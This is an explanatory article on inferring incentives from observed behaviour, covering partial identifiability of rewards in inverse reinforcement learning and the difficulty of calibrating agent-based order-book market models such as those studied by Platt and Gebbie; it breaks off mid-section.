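# Identifying Incentives from Behaviour in Market Models and AI Systems

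## What it means to identify an incentive from behaviour

Identifying an incentive from behaviour means inferring what an agent gains or avoids by acting, when an observer can see the actions, or only their effects, but not the motive. Economists try to do this to predict how people will respond to new conditions, such as a tax that no government has tried. Computer scientists try to do it so that a machine can learn a task from demonstrations, since people can often show what they want more easily than they can write it down. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both traditions in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and find that, in both, more than one set of preferences can explain the same behaviour. Researchers who simulate financial markets face a related problem, made harder because they usually see prices but not the traders.

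### Simulated markets and calibration

An agent-based model simulates many individual agents who follow rules, and their actions produce market or social outcomes. In a traffic simulation of this kind, the programmer tells each simulated driver when to brake and when to change lane, and any jams arise from those rules, without an equation for a jam. Simulated markets work the same way. *The Problem of Calibrating an Agent-Based Model of High-Frequency Trading* (Platt and Gebbie, 2016) examines a model in which slow and fast traders send orders to a shared order book. The program matches buyers with sellers at the end of each simulated minute, and the last trade sets the price.

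The rules contain numbers that the modeller has to choose. A behavioural parameter describes how an agent acts, for instance how often it places orders. An incentive parameter describes what the agent gains or avoids, for instance its risk aversion or its weight on profit. Calibration means choosing these numbers so that the model's output resembles observed data. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) describes it as fine-tuning them until the two match. A traffic modeller might adjust the gap that simulated drivers keep until the simulated jams are as long as the real ones.

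To do this systematically the modeller needs a single number for how bad the match is, the misfit function. Platt and Gebbie reduced one-minute prices of a share listed in Johannesburg to five statistics, among them the mean, the standard deviation and a measure of how heavy the tails are. If g(θ) lists the average gaps between the simulated and the real statistics when the parameters take the values θ, their misfit function is

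f(θ) = g(θ)ᵀ W g(θ),

where W is a matrix of weights that takes account of how precisely the real data determine each statistic. Calibration is then a search for the θ that makes f smallest.

### Decisions, rewards and planners

Work on individual decision-makers uses a different vocabulary, based on the Markov decision process, which describes a situation where someone acts repeatedly and each action affects what comes next. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) defines it by its states, its actions, the probabilities that an action in one state leads to another, a distribution over starting states, a reward function and a discount rate that makes later rewards count for less. For a woman travelling to work, the state is her location, the weather and the traffic, the actions are cycling and taking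 the bus, and the probabilities include the chance that the bus arrives by nine.

Her policy is the rule that gives her action, or the probability of each action, in each state. For example, she takes the bus on nine rainy days in ten. Her reward function assigns numbers to situations and actions, perhaps minus one for each minute of travel and minus five for arriving wet.

The planner is the rule that turns a reward function into a policy, and it need not be rational. For example, two commuters may dislike delay and rain equally. One compares every route and takes the best, while the other repeats whatever he did yesterday, so they end up with different policies from the same rewards.

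Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring a reward function from an observed policy or from recorded actions. Skalse and colleagues describe it as inverting a model of the expert's planning, so it requires an assumption about the planner, here called the assumed planner. In ordinary reinforcement learning, developers supply a reward, here called the training reward, and an algorithm adjusts an agent's policy by trial and error to collect more of it. The trained system may then pursue the training reward or something else.

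### Identifiability and the identified set

A parameter is identifiable when no two of its values produce the same distribution of observable data. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) surveys the many meanings economists have given the word "identification" and traces them all to the question of whether an observer with unlimited data of the kind available would know the parameter. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) gives the usual mathematical form, which requires the map θ ↦ P_θ, from each parameter value to the distribution of data it generates, to be one-to-one. An observer who knows the distribution can then invert the map to recover θ.

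When the map is not one-to-one, the observer can still find the identified set, which contains all the parameter values or reward functions compatible with the data and the assumptions. If a parent steps on the bathroom scales holding a child and the dial shows 80 kilograms, the identified set contains every pair of positive weights that adds up to 80. Repeating the measurement will not reveal how the weight is divided between parent and child, but the observer can conclude that the child weighs less than 80 kilograms.

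Whether a parameter is identifiable depends on what counts as the data and on the model. *Alleviating Non-identifiability* (Wang, Ren and Yang, 2024) describes non-identifiability in simulated markets as different parameters producing series that are indistinguishable under a particular measure of distance. A parameter might therefore be identifiable from a full record of prices but not from a few statistics that summarise it. Lewbel points out that identification always requires a model, even in a randomised experiment, because only a model connects the parameter to the data.

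### One choice and three agents

A small example shows most of the difficulty of identifying an incentive from behaviour. Suppose an observer watches an agent choose between A and B many times, and the agent picks A 88% of the time. The odds of picking A are 88 to 12, so the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) are about 2.

The observer assumes that the planner follows the softmax rule, the standard formula for choices that favour the better option without always selecting it:

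P(A) = exp(β r_A) / [exp(β r_A) + exp(β r_B)].

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two options and β is the choice precision. At β = 0 the agent tosses a coin, and as β grows it takes the better option almost every time. Dividing P(A) by P(B) and taking logarithms gives

ln [P(A) / P(B)] = β (r_A − r_B).

Adding ten to both rewards does not affect the choices, so they depend only on the difference, d = r_A − r_B. This difference enters only through the product βd, so the observer has learned that βd = 2 but not the value of d itself.

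Many pairs (β, d) satisfy βd = 2. An agent with (2, 1) is fairly precise and mildly prefers A. An agent with (0.5, 4) is careless but prefers A much more strongly. An agent with (−2, −1) would be better off with B but tends to choose whichever option is worse for it. All three pick A 88% of the time, so observing more of these choices cannot tell them apart. The identified set is the whole curve βd = 2, which has one branch where both numbers are positive and one where both are negative.

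An observer who learns either number from another source can calculate the other. If β is 2, d must be 1; if d is 4, β must be 0.5. Weaker knowledge rules out only part of the curve. Skalse and colleagues define their softmax planners with a precision above zero. This definition, not the agent's choices, rules out (−2, −1). The observer can then conclude that the agent prefers A, but not by how much. An impossibility theorem shows that, for every policy, a change in the planner can likewise be offset by a change in the reward.

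Researchers often settle the scale by convention. Rawat and Rust's softmax formula divides values by a scale σ, which is one over the precision. When they later recover differences in value from log-odds, they omit σ, which amounts to setting it to 1. Lewbel would call this a free normalisation if the goal were only to predict the same choice again, because the prediction doesn't depend on how the scale is set. But the scale matters a good deal when comparing how much two people care about something. van Maanen and Miletić (2020), in *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models*, show that a softmax learning model is unidentified unless the researcher fixes either the precision or the weight a person places on reward, and they remark that 100 points in an experiment need not be worth the same to every participant. A participant who picks the better option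 more consistently than another may want the points more, or may only be paying closer attention. *Sample size matters when estimating test–retest reliability of behaviour* fits two families of models to the same kind of choices, one with a parameter for precision and the other with a parameter for sensitivity to reward.

Even the meaning of β is unsettled. Rawat and Rust explain that in the economic tradition, an agent always takes the option it likes best, and its choices look random because the observer can't see some of the factors that influence them. In machine learning, the usual interpretation is that the agent directly prefers to mix its actions. Both interpretations lead to the same softmax probabilities.

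When actions have later consequences, the log-odds reflect differences in long-run value, which is the immediate reward plus the value of what the agent expects to follow from the action. Separating the immediate reward from the rest requires further assumptions.

### Why an estimate may fail to settle

When an estimation procedure gives different answers on different attempts, or an answer with very large error bars, the cause may be the model, the amount of data or the computation. Distinguishing these causes matters because their remedies differ.

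Exact equivalence means that two parameter values give identical data, as (2, 1) and (0.5, 4) do. In *Structural Estimation of Behavioral Heterogeneity*, Shi and Zheng (2018) found an example in their own market model. The return in each period equals the traders' total demand multiplied by a number for how strongly demand moves the price. Doubling that number and halving the intensity with which both kinds of trader trade leaves every return unchanged. Timid traders with a large effect on prices therefore produce the same returns as bold traders with a small effect. Shi and Zheng set the price effect to 1 and proved that the remaining parameters can then be recovered.

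More data of the same kind cannot distinguish agents that are exactly equivalent, though a different kind of data may. Suppose an experimenter adds to option B a bonus worth exactly one unit of reward. The (2, 1) agent now picks A half the time, the (0.5, 4) agent 82% of the time and the (−2, −1) agent 98% of the time. This test works only because the experimenter knows what the bonus is worth to the agent in units of reward. If the bonus is money, that value is unknown and the problem of scale returns.

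Weak identification means that different parameter values give different data in principle, but the differences are too small to use in practice. The misfit function has a lowest point but is nearly flat around it in some direction. For example, two agents that strongly favour A, with log-odds of 6 and 7, pick it 99.75% and 99.91% of the time. Over 100 choices, the first has a 78% chance of never picking B and the second a 91% chance, so an unbroken run of As is weak evidence of which agent made them. Over 100,000 choices, they are expected to pick B about 247 and 91 times, which makes them easy to tell apart. Lewbel therefore treats weak identification as a finite-sample problem that fades as the sample grows. Until then, he warns, the usual standard errors are also unreliable, because they are calculated from the function's curvature, which is nearly zero in the flat direction.

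Identification may require far more data than exists. *Can Agent-Based Models Probe Market Microstructure?* (2016), Platt and Gebbie's second study, reports very similar dynamics across a very large region of parameter space. More varied data sometimes helps more than a larger amount of the same kind. In *Multi-objective Bayesian inference in an agent-based model of zebrafish patterns* (2026), two of the parameters became identifiable only with several experiments.

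Search failure occurs when the optimiser, the algorithm that looks for the smallest misfit, stops at a local minimum, a point lower than everything nearby but not the lowest there is. This can happen even when the parameter is identifiable. More data does little to help. The remedy is a better algorithm, more starting points or more computing time. Computing time can be scarce. Each of Platt and Gebbie's runs with one algorithm took about seven hours on a powerful workstation, although they averaged only five simulations for each set of parameters they tried.

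The causes are easier to separate in theory than in a set of results. Platt and Gebbie started that algorithm from 20 random positions, obtained surprisingly different parameters, and took this as a strong sign of local minima. Yet more than half of the runs reached a similar misfit. If the misfits had clearly differed, some runs must have failed to reach the lowest one. Different parameters with similar misfits could equally come from a flat valley or from exact equivalence.

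An estimate can also converge on the wrong value if the observer assumes a planner or model that differs from the true one, a problem called misspecification. If the true precision is 2 and the true reward difference is 1, an observer who assumes a precision of 1 will infer a reward difference of 2, and a larger sample will narrow the error bars without correcting the estimate. *Testing, not presuming, adequacy* (2026), a paper on calibrating simulations of social networks, distinguishes whether parameters can be recovered within a simulator from whether the simulator fits reality, and notes that a model can pass a check on the first and fail one on the second.

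### What the observer sees

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the observer sees the agent's own actions and the states in which it took them. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate what travellers care about when they choose a route. With enough such records, the observer can learn the agent's policy, at least in the states it visits, but the incentives behind that policy remain ambiguous.

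Someone calibrating a market model usually has much less data. Di Molfetta (2016), in *On parameter identifiability problem in Agent Based economical models*, writes the observed quantity, such as national output or unemployment, as a projection of all the agents' states onto a single aggregate. Shi and Zheng use two series, the price and an estimate of the asset's underlying value. Platt and Gebbie have one price per minute.

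Their model nevertheless contains a softmax rule much like the one above. Each slow trader chooses between following recent price movements and betting on a return to underlying value, with probabilities that depend on the profit from each strategy divided by a parameter ζ, so 1/ζ acts as the precision. Profit in the model is measured in currency. An observer who could see the traders switch strategies, and who accepted that they care only about profit in those units, could calculate ζ from the log-odds, but the price series does not record who switched. The Brock–Hommes model, a standard test case in which traders move between forecasting rules, has a similar parameter called the intensity of choice. *Adapting Neural Posterior Estimators for Simulation-Based Inference in Agent-Based Models* (2026) tests a calibration method on a version of this model, but the four parameters to be inferred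 describe how two types of trader forecast prices and do not include the intensity of choice.

To identify incentives, someone calibrating a market model must therefore use prices to infer what the traders did, then use those actions to infer what the traders wanted. The softmax example concerns only the second step.

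## The market evidence that agent behaviour stays hidden in prices

Platt and Gebbie attempted the first of these steps, inferring what traders did from prices, in two simulated markets. In both, they learned something about how traders price their orders but very little about how many traders there are or how often they act. They suspect that order matching on an exchange destroys this information before it reaches the price.

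### How an order book sets a price

*The Calibration of Financial Agent-Based Models* (Platt, 2017) describes the kind of market that both studies simulate. A limit order states a quantity and the worst price the trader will accept. If nobody on the other side offers that price, the order waits in the limit order book, the exchange's list of unfilled orders, until a match arrives or the trader cancels it. A market order trades immediately at the best price available. The highest waiting buy price is the best bid, and the lowest waiting sell price is the best ask. The gap between them is the spread, and their average is the mid price.

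Suppose the best bid is 50.00, and sellers are offering 100 shares at 50.10 and 200 shares at 50.20. The mid price is 50.05. A market order to buy 150 shares takes all the shares at 50.10 and 50 of those at 50.20, so the best ask becomes 50.20 and the mid price rises to 50.10. The mid price would also have risen to 50.10 if the sellers at 50.10 had cancelled their orders instead. Someone who sees only the mid price can't tell which of these happened.

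Many models of daily trading do without the book and calculate the price from a formula. Jericevich, McKechnie and Gebbie (2021), in *Calibrating an adaptive Farmer-Joshi agent-based model for financial markets*, study a well-known example. Apart from random noise, its price follows

next price = current price × exp(net orders / liquidity),

where net orders are purchases minus sales, and liquidity is a number for how much trading the market can absorb. Every order in this formula moves the price by a predictable amount. In an order book, the effect of an order depends on what else is waiting, and a limit order far from the best price may never affect the price at all. An earlier researcher, Fabretti, had calibrated the Farmer–Joshi model with some success in 2013. Platt and Gebbie took over Fabretti's method to see whether it would work on markets with an order book.

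### The first study: one parameter out of ten

Jacob Leal and colleagues designed the first model to study flash crashes, which are sudden collapses in price. Its slow traders price their limit orders by the rule

order price = last price × (1 + δ) × (1 + z),

where δ is a constant drift and z is a random number with standard deviation σ_z. The size of an order depends on the trader's strategy. Trend followers trade more when the price has just moved a lot, and the others trade more when the price is far from the asset's underlying value. Fast traders become active only after a large enough price movement. They then buy or sell at random, at a price close to the best one on the other side of the book.

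Platt and Gebbie left ten parameters free: δ, σ_z, one for the volatility of the underlying value, five for order sizes, and two for the numbers of slow and fast traders. The data were 2,300 one-minute mid prices of Anglo American, a mining company, from November 2013. The misfit function compared five statistics of the log price: its mean, its standard deviation, its kurtosis (the heaviness of its tails), the largest gap between the real and simulated cumulative distributions, and the Hurst exponent, which describes how fluctuations grow with the length of time.

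The first search algorithm ran 20 times and the second ran ten times. Only the parameter δ converged. The first algorithm started δ at values between 0 and 0.1, and the 95% interval for its average final value was 0.0004 to 0.0021. The number of fast traders started between 100 and 10,000, and the interval for its average final value was still 3,611 to 7,746 with the first algorithm and 3,335 to 7,881 with the second.

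Even these wide intervals understate how much the estimates varied between runs, because they describe the average over the runs and would shrink if Platt and Gebbie added more. Their standard error for the number of fast traders implies that individual runs had a standard deviation of about 4,400. The search therefore left the estimates more scattered than numbers drawn at random from the starting range, which would have a standard deviation of about 2,900.

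To see why, Platt and Gebbie varied the parameters two at a time and plotted the misfit at 1,000 points for each pair. The drift δ produced a smooth surface with an obvious low region, and σ_z had a similar but much weaker effect. The volatility of the underlying value produced a trend obscured by many small bumps. The other seven parameters, including the two trader counts, had small, haphazard effects. Their worst combinations gave a misfit of about 5,000, while a badly chosen δ gave more than 20 million.

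Because five statistics can't generally determine ten parameters, Platt and Gebbie repeated the exercise with only four free parameters (δ, σ_z and the two numbers of traders). δ again had by far the narrowest interval relative to its starting range, and the interval for the number of fast traders widened to between 2,082 and 8,935. A shortage of statistics therefore can't be the whole explanation for the wide intervals.

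This failure limits how such models can be used. Platt and Gebbie had hoped to estimate how far fast trading had spread in South Africa after the Johannesburg exchange changed the fees that had made it largely unprofitable, but they concluded that the model made this essentially impossible. Jacob Leal and colleagues had varied the number of fast traders in the model to see how it affects flash crashes. If nobody can estimate that number from data, it is hard to know whether the same change would have the same effect in a real market. Yet the model passes the field's usual test of realism, which is to reproduce the heavy tails of real returns and their tendency to alternate between calm and turbulent periods.

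The success with δ is modest. A drift of 0.1% a minute would compound to roughly a tenfold rise in the price over 2,300 minutes, which would clearly change two of the five statistics, the mean and the standard deviation of the log price. An observer could rule out such a drift without any model of traders, by comparing the first price with the last. The best-fitting values of δ from the two algorithms were 0.00004 and 0.00002, which imply rises of about 10% and 5%. Both lie well below the intervals that the same algorithms produced. The interval from the four-parameter runs, 0.0016 to 0.0063, does not overlap with the second algorithm's interval from the ten-parameter runs. The data show only that the drift must be close to zero.

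### The second study: order prices against order rates

Platt and Gebbie wondered whether the first model's pricing rule was responsible, since its slow traders set their prices without looking at the order book. *Can Agent-Based Models Probe Market Microstructure?* applies the same method and share prices to a model by Preis and colleagues, in which traders do look at the book. This model has 250 liquidity providers, who place limit orders, and 250 liquidity takers, who place market orders. Every order is for one unit.

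Three of the six free parameters are rates. The limit-order rate sets how often providers place orders, the market-order rate sets how often takers do, and the cancellation rate is the chance that a waiting order disappears in a given step. A fourth parameter, Δ_S, is the amount by which the takers' shared probability of buying moves up or down at each step. This probability starts at one half and tends to return to it.

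The last two parameters, λ₀ and C_λ, determine how far from the best price on the other side of the book the providers place their orders. The average distance is roughly

λ = λ₀ (1 + C_λ × imbalance),

where the imbalance is the current distance of the takers' buying probability from one half, divided by its typical distance. With the original values, λ₀ = 100 and C_λ = 10, providers place orders about 100 price steps away when buying and selling are balanced. When the imbalance is at its typical size, they place them about 1,100 steps away.

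When all six parameters were free, 20 runs fit the data about equally well but ended with different parameter values. Even λ₀ varied about as much between runs as random draws from its starting range would. Platt and Gebbie then ran eight searches for λ₀ and C_λ alone, with the other four parameters fixed at their best-fitting values. In a separate experiment, they searched for those four parameters. The table gives 95% intervals for the average estimate in each case.

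| Parameter | Starting range | All six free | Only its own group free |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ₀ | 0 to 200 | 137 to 191 | 193.3 to 196.6 |
| C_λ | 0 to 20 | 11.1 to 21.3 | 18.7 to 19.4 |
| Limit-order rate | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.155 to 0.252 | 0.117 to 0.193 |
| Market-order rate | 0 to 0.1 | 0.069 to 0.101 | 0.061 to 0.092 |
| Cancellation rate | 0 to 0.1 | 0.055 to 0.078 | 0.065 to 0.096 |
| Δ_S | 0 to 0.1 | 0.027 to 0.057 | 0.016 to 0.041 |

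In the last column, the intervals for λ₀ and C_λ cover less than 4% of their starting ranges, while those for the other four parameters cover between a fifth and a third. Likewise, the misfit surface for λ₀ and C_λ has a clear minimum, but those for the other four are mostly flat, except where the simulated market breaks down because cancellations and purchases empty the book.

The comparison is somewhat uneven, since two parameters are easier to estimate than four. Fixing the other parameters also prevents them from compensating for a change in λ₀ or C_λ. The best-fitting set from the six-parameter search had λ₀ = 180 and C_λ = 33, both outside the tight intervals in the table, even though Platt and Gebbie took the four fixed values from that set. The tight estimates also sit near the top of their starting ranges, so the choice of range may have influenced them. The agreement between the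 eight runs shows that the search is repeatable, but not that it found the best value, let alone the true one.

In real markets, purchases tend to follow purchases and sales tend to follow sales, and this persistence fades slowly. Platt and Gebbie confirmed it in the Anglo American trades. Their simulated trades lack it when the parameter Δ_S has its original value of 0.001, but have it at the calibrated value of about 0.033. Lowering Δ_S from the calibrated value makes the persistence disappear, while changing any other single parameter does not.

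The misfit follows the same pattern. With the cancellation rate near its calibrated value, the fit is worse when Δ_S is below about 0.03 and roughly constant above it. The prices therefore give a lower bound on Δ_S but no upper bound, although the interval in the table, 0.016 to 0.041, appears to give both. Still, the calibration recovered a real feature of the traders' behaviour from prices alone, since none of the five statistics measures the sequence of purchases and sales.

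### Why matching might hide behaviour

Platt and Gebbie's explanation, which they call a conjecture, starts from an argument by Bouchaud, Farmer and Lillo that prices depend on the response to each individual order and on the flow of orders, including its persistence in one direction. In the Preis model, λ₀ and C_λ set the prices of individual orders and Δ_S shapes the flow. On Platt and Gebbie's account, the three rates directly affect neither the response nor the flow, so changing them within reasonable limits leaves the price series largely unchanged. In a model with a price formula, by contrast, the equation connects each parameter to the price.

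There is considerable support for the view that prices hide agents' behaviour. The two models price orders differently, yet in both of them the parameters in the pricing rule have the clearest effect on the misfit. Real traders also have reasons to hide their plans. A large investor who wants to buy a million shares will usually split the purchase into many small orders, because a single large order would reveal the plan and move the price. Platt and Gebbie cite this practice as the cause of the long runs of purchases and sales. Because of it, even the order book contains only a fraction of what people intend to trade, and the price contains less information still.

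Work on "zero-intelligence" traders, who place and cancel orders at random, gives further support. Farmer, Patelli and Zovko (2003), in *The Predictive Power of Zero Intelligence in Financial Markets*, tested such a model on eleven shares traded in London. They measured the rates of orders and cancellations directly from a record of about six million of them, instead of inferring the rates from prices. They used these rates to predict each share's average spread and the speed of its price movements. The predictions accounted for 96% of the variation between shares in spread and 76% of the variation in speed.

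Traders with no goals or strategies can therefore produce realistic differences between markets, so those differences may reveal little about the goals and strategies of real traders. *The virtues and vices of equilibrium and the future of financial economics* (2008) concludes that the structure of this kind of auction seems to matter more than strategy. The sample is only eleven shares, though, and the model has flaws. *An empirical behavioral model of liquidity and volatility* (2007) reports that it gets the absolute size of spreads and price movements wrong, that its returns have tails that are too thin, and that its successive returns are correlated in a way that real ones are not. Real markets may still show traces of strategy in the features the model gets wrong.

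The zero-intelligence work also creates a difficulty for Platt and Gebbie's explanation. The limit-order rate, the market-order rate and the cancellation rate are the parameters that supposedly leave little trace in prices. Yet they are what Farmer and colleagues mean by order flow, and in their model these rates largely determine how prices behave. Write M for the market-order rate, L for the limit-order rate, X for the cancellation rate and S for the size of an order. The speed at which the price wanders is

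D = k M^(5/2) X^(1/2) / (S^(1/2) L²),

where k is a constant. Doubling the limit-order rate cuts D to a quarter, which is hardly a faint trace. But multiplying the cancellation rate by sixteen restores D to its old value. An observer who knows only D learns one combination of the rates and can't separate them, much as the observer of repeated choices learned βd but not β or d.

In the same model, some changes are undetectable if the observer counts time in orders and cancellations instead of minutes. For example, doubling all three rates makes everything happen twice as fast but leaves the statistical properties of the sequence of events exactly the same. An observer with a clock could detect the change.

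So the rates may be hard to recover because they can compensate for one another, rather than because they have little effect. Platt and Gebbie's results do not show which explanation is right. A trade-off would appear as a narrow valley in the misfit surface, with low misfit along its length and higher misfit on either side. Their surfaces are jagged in the first study and flat over wide areas in the second. The flatness may only mean that the five statistics are insensitive to the parameters, and the jaggedness may come partly from random variation, because they averaged only five simulations at each point. Their results look more like weak identification, given these statistics and this amount of computing, than proof that different traders generate identical prices.

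### Whether matching is the cause

Platt and Gebbie discuss weaknesses in their misfit function, whose weights strongly favour the mean and the standard deviation. In the first study, an error in the standard deviation counts about 27,000 times as much as an error of the same size in the kurtosis. So the calibrated models match the mean and standard deviation quite well, but in both studies their kurtosis is around twice the real value. A parameter that mainly affects extreme price movements would barely change the misfit.

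The second weakness is that Platt and Gebbie obtained the weights by inverting a nearly singular matrix, so small errors in its entries can become large errors in the weights. They reply that the same weights give smooth surfaces for δ, λ₀ and C_λ, so the noise elsewhere probably comes from the models. This reply addresses the second weakness better than the first, because weights that favour the mean and the standard deviation will give clear results for the parameters that move them. *Towards Calibrating Financial Market Simulators with High-frequency Data* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) later reduced the region of near-equal fits for λ₀ and C_λ by using a different misfit function and prices recorded every second.

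There is also evidence that matching is not the only cause. Jericevich and colleagues calibrated the Farmer–Joshi model, which has no order book, to eleven years of Anglo American's daily closing prices. Separate runs again gave very different parameters with similar misfits, and many of the misfit surfaces were flat or haphazard. A formula that adds up everyone's orders also discards information, because many different combinations of traders can produce the same total. The matching in Platt and Gebbie's first model is not especially realistic either. They compare its once-a-minute matching to the auction that closes a trading day.

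A later model from the same research group matches orders continuously, using software that imitates a real exchange. Jericevich, Chang and Gebbie (2021), in *Simulation and estimation of an agent-based market-model with a matching engine*, calibrated five of its parameters against nine statistics. They still describe the role of matching as a hypothesis and call their calibration indicative rather than robust. Comparisons between different models can't separate the effect of matching from the models' other differences. A proper test would put the same traders in two markets, one with an order book and one with a price formula, and calibrate both to the same data.

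### From behaviour to incentives

The abstract of the 2016 version of *Can Agent-Based Models Probe Market Microstructure?* describes the parameters that are hard to calibrate as "exclusively related to agent behaviors and incentives". The experiments don't support the mention of incentives, because neither study estimated a utility function, a weight on profit or risk aversion. The traders in the Preis model have no goals, only probabilities of placing and cancelling orders. In the Jacob Leal model, profit does affect how slow traders switch strategies, but Platt and Gebbie held the switching parameter ζ at 1 throughout. The abstract of the 2018 journal version refers instead to "behavioral rules and population dynamics", and leaves open whether the calibration method or the structure of the market causes the difficulty.

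Market structure and behaviour also overlap. Providers choose how far from the best price to place an order, just as they choose when to place it, so λ₀ and C_λ are behavioural parameters too. Δ_S, for which the prices give a lower limit, is also behavioural. The two studies therefore support the narrower claim that, with these models and statistics, one-minute prices provide more information about the prices traders choose than about the number of traders and the timing of their orders.

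This still makes it harder to infer incentives, because someone who can't establish how often traders cancel their orders has little basis for asking why. Better records would do more to show how often traders cancel than to explain their reasons. Farmer and colleagues could measure traders' impatience from the proportion of market orders and the cancellation rate. But they note that this impatience might be a rational response to new information or an emotional reaction, and they leave the causes of order flow for later research.

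The Farmer–Joshi study comes closer to estimating an incentive. Jericevich and colleagues added a rule by which traders favour whichever strategy has recently earned more, and they left two of its parameters free. One is the period over which traders add up their profits, which was 45 days in the best fit from one algorithm and 54 days in the best fit from another. The other, Γ, controls how sharply traders respond to a given difference in profit, as ζ does, and a smaller Γ means a sharper response. Its best-fitting values were 0.57 and 0.13, so traders were more than four times as responsive in one calibration as in the other. Even an exact value of Γ would describe only how strongly traders respond to profit, because the desire for profit is built into the model.

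## The reply that better data and better estimation recover the parameters

Platt and Gebbie could not recover the order rates from five statistics of one-minute prices, perhaps because the data were too limited and the method was poor. Exchanges record much more than the mid price, including trading volume and the spread, and newer estimation methods don't need hand-picked statistics. Researchers have since tried both richer data and newer methods, partly on the same models.

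### Adding more kinds of data

Wang and colleagues give a mathematical argument for using richer data. They start with a single feature, a series recorded over time such as the mid price. The non-identifiable set for that feature contains every parameter setting whose misfit is below a small threshold ε. The set's size, as a share of all allowed settings, is the probability that a setting drawn at random belongs to it. The set can contain settings that are exactly equivalent and settings that only fit about equally well.

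With K features there are K such sets, and a setting remains in doubt only if it belongs to all of them. To find how fast this intersection shrinks, let β₁ be the share of all settings that fit the first feature. Let β₂ be the share of those settings that also fit the second feature, and so on. (These overlap ratios have nothing to do with the choice precision β.) The share of settings that fit all K features is the product of the ratios, and it has an upper bound:

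β₁ × β₂ × … × β_K ≤ [(β₁² + β₂² + … + β_K²) / K]^(K/2).

The bound falls with each new feature whose squared ratio is smaller than the average of the earlier squared ratios. If the ratios stay well below 1, the bound falls exponentially. A feature that the others already determine has a ratio of 1 and rules out nothing.

The table shows an example with 10,000 settings and invented ratios.

| Features used | Ratio of the newest feature (invented) | Settings left | Share left | Upper bound |
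|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 4,000 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1,200 | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 240 | 0.024 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 240 | 0.024 | 0.104 |

The fourth feature duplicates the others, so the same 240 settings remain, but the bound rises and is no longer informative.

To search the intersection, Wang and colleagues calculate a setting's misfit on each feature and minimise the largest one. The largest misfit is below the threshold exactly when all of them are, whereas the average can be below it even when the setting fits one feature badly. With a threshold of 0.1, for example, misfits of 0.02 and 0.14 average 0.08, although the setting fails on the second feature.

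They tested this on the Preis model, the second of the two models Platt and Gebbie had calibrated. Their six features were the mid price, volume traded, return, spread, and the volumes waiting at the best bid and best ask. They simulated a market with known parameters, then tried 10,000 combinations of the limit-order rate and the market-order rate. Each extra feature up to the fourth ruled out more combinations, and with four features only the true combination was left. The last two features had ratios of 1.00 and added nothing.

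This result is striking because these are two of the rates that Platt and Gebbie could not determine. But the test held the other four parameters at their true values, so it couldn't detect a trade-off like the one between the limit-order and cancellation rates in the zero-intelligence model. Using the volume traded also makes part of the problem easy. Every market order in the Preis model is for one unit, so the volume traded in a second equals the number of market orders. An observer who sees the volume can therefore measure the market-order rate almost directly, with little need to infer it from prices.

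Wang and colleagues then calibrated all six parameters to ten synthetic datasets, each an hour long with one observation per second. Using all six features gave the closest match on seven datasets and came second or third on the other three. The average distance between simulated and target data was 18% lower than with the mid price alone. However, the score averaged the distance over all six features, which favours calibrating to all six. Wang and colleagues report how well the simulated data matched the target data, but not how close the estimates came to the true parameters, which they had chosen themselves.

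Their one real dataset covers an hour of trading in a single share on the Shenzhen exchange in 2019. Calibrating to the mid price, volume and returns together reduced the error in the mid price by 27.5% compared with calibrating to the mid price alone. The extra features may have helped because the misfit function, the Wasserstein distance, compares how often each value occurs but ignores the order of the values, and returns restore some information about order. An unlucky search in one of the two calibrations could also explain a difference of this size.

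Multi-feature calibration mainly helps with weak identification. It doesn't address search failure, and Wang and colleagues warn that the optimiser may still miss the best setting even when it is unique. Adding a feature can remove an exact equivalence only if the equivalent settings differ on that feature. In Shi and Zheng's model, for example, no statistic calculated from returns can separate the timid traders from the bold ones, but a record of how much they traded could.

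### Replacing the search for a best fit

A Bayesian method does not look for a single best setting. It starts with a prior, a distribution that describes which parameter values are plausible before seeing the data, and uses the data to turn it into a posterior. For any two settings,

posterior odds = prior odds × (probability of the data under the first / probability of the data under the second).

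If two parameter settings are exactly equivalent, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. Bayesian estimation can't distinguish the settings, but it reveals the problem because the posterior stays as wide as the prior along the direction in which settings are equivalent. A search that returns one best setting doesn't show that others fit equally well.

Platt (2019), in *A Comparison of Economic Agent-Based Model Calibration Methods*, tested a Bayesian method against three misfit functions, each combined with two search algorithms. Platt generated data from models with known parameters and measured how far each estimate was from the true value. In the simplest model, each value is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus noise, and the true fraction was 0.7. The Bayesian estimate was 0.667, while the others ranged from 0.657 to 0.788. One misfit function barely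 changed when a constant was added to every value in a series, so it created an ambiguity that was not in the data.

Across the models, the Bayesian method consistently came closer to the true parameters. Platt nevertheless concluded that calibration methods need further development before they can determine the parameters of large models, such as one of the British housing market with about 100 parameters. The scoring may also have favoured the Bayesian method, which can have a smaller error than a search even when the data provide no information about the parameters. Platt used the average of the posterior, which lies near the middle of the allowed range when the data contain little information, whereas a search can end anywhere. If the true value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, always guessing 0.5 gives a root-mean-square error of 0.29, and guessing at random gives 0.41.

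Neural posterior estimation is a newer Bayesian method. The researcher draws thousands of parameter settings from the prior, simulates a market with each, and trains a neural network to estimate which settings are likely to have produced a given series. Given real data, the trained network returns a posterior. This removes the search for the lowest misfit, and the network learns which aspects of the data matter. The method therefore addresses both search failure and the weak identification caused by badly chosen statistics, though training the network can fail.

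Stillman, Baggott and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Calibration of Market Simulations using Neural Density Estimators and Embedding Networks*, applied it to six parameters of the extended Chiarella model. In this model the price changes in proportion to total demand, which comes from three types of trader. Fundamental traders buy when the price is below the asset's underlying value, and a parameter κ sets how strongly they respond. Noise traders buy and sell at random, and a parameter σ sets how much. The demand of momentum traders is

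m × tanh(s × recent trend),

where tanh is a curve that is nearly straight around zero and levels off at −1 and 1. A second group of momentum traders responds to faster price movements and has its own m and s.

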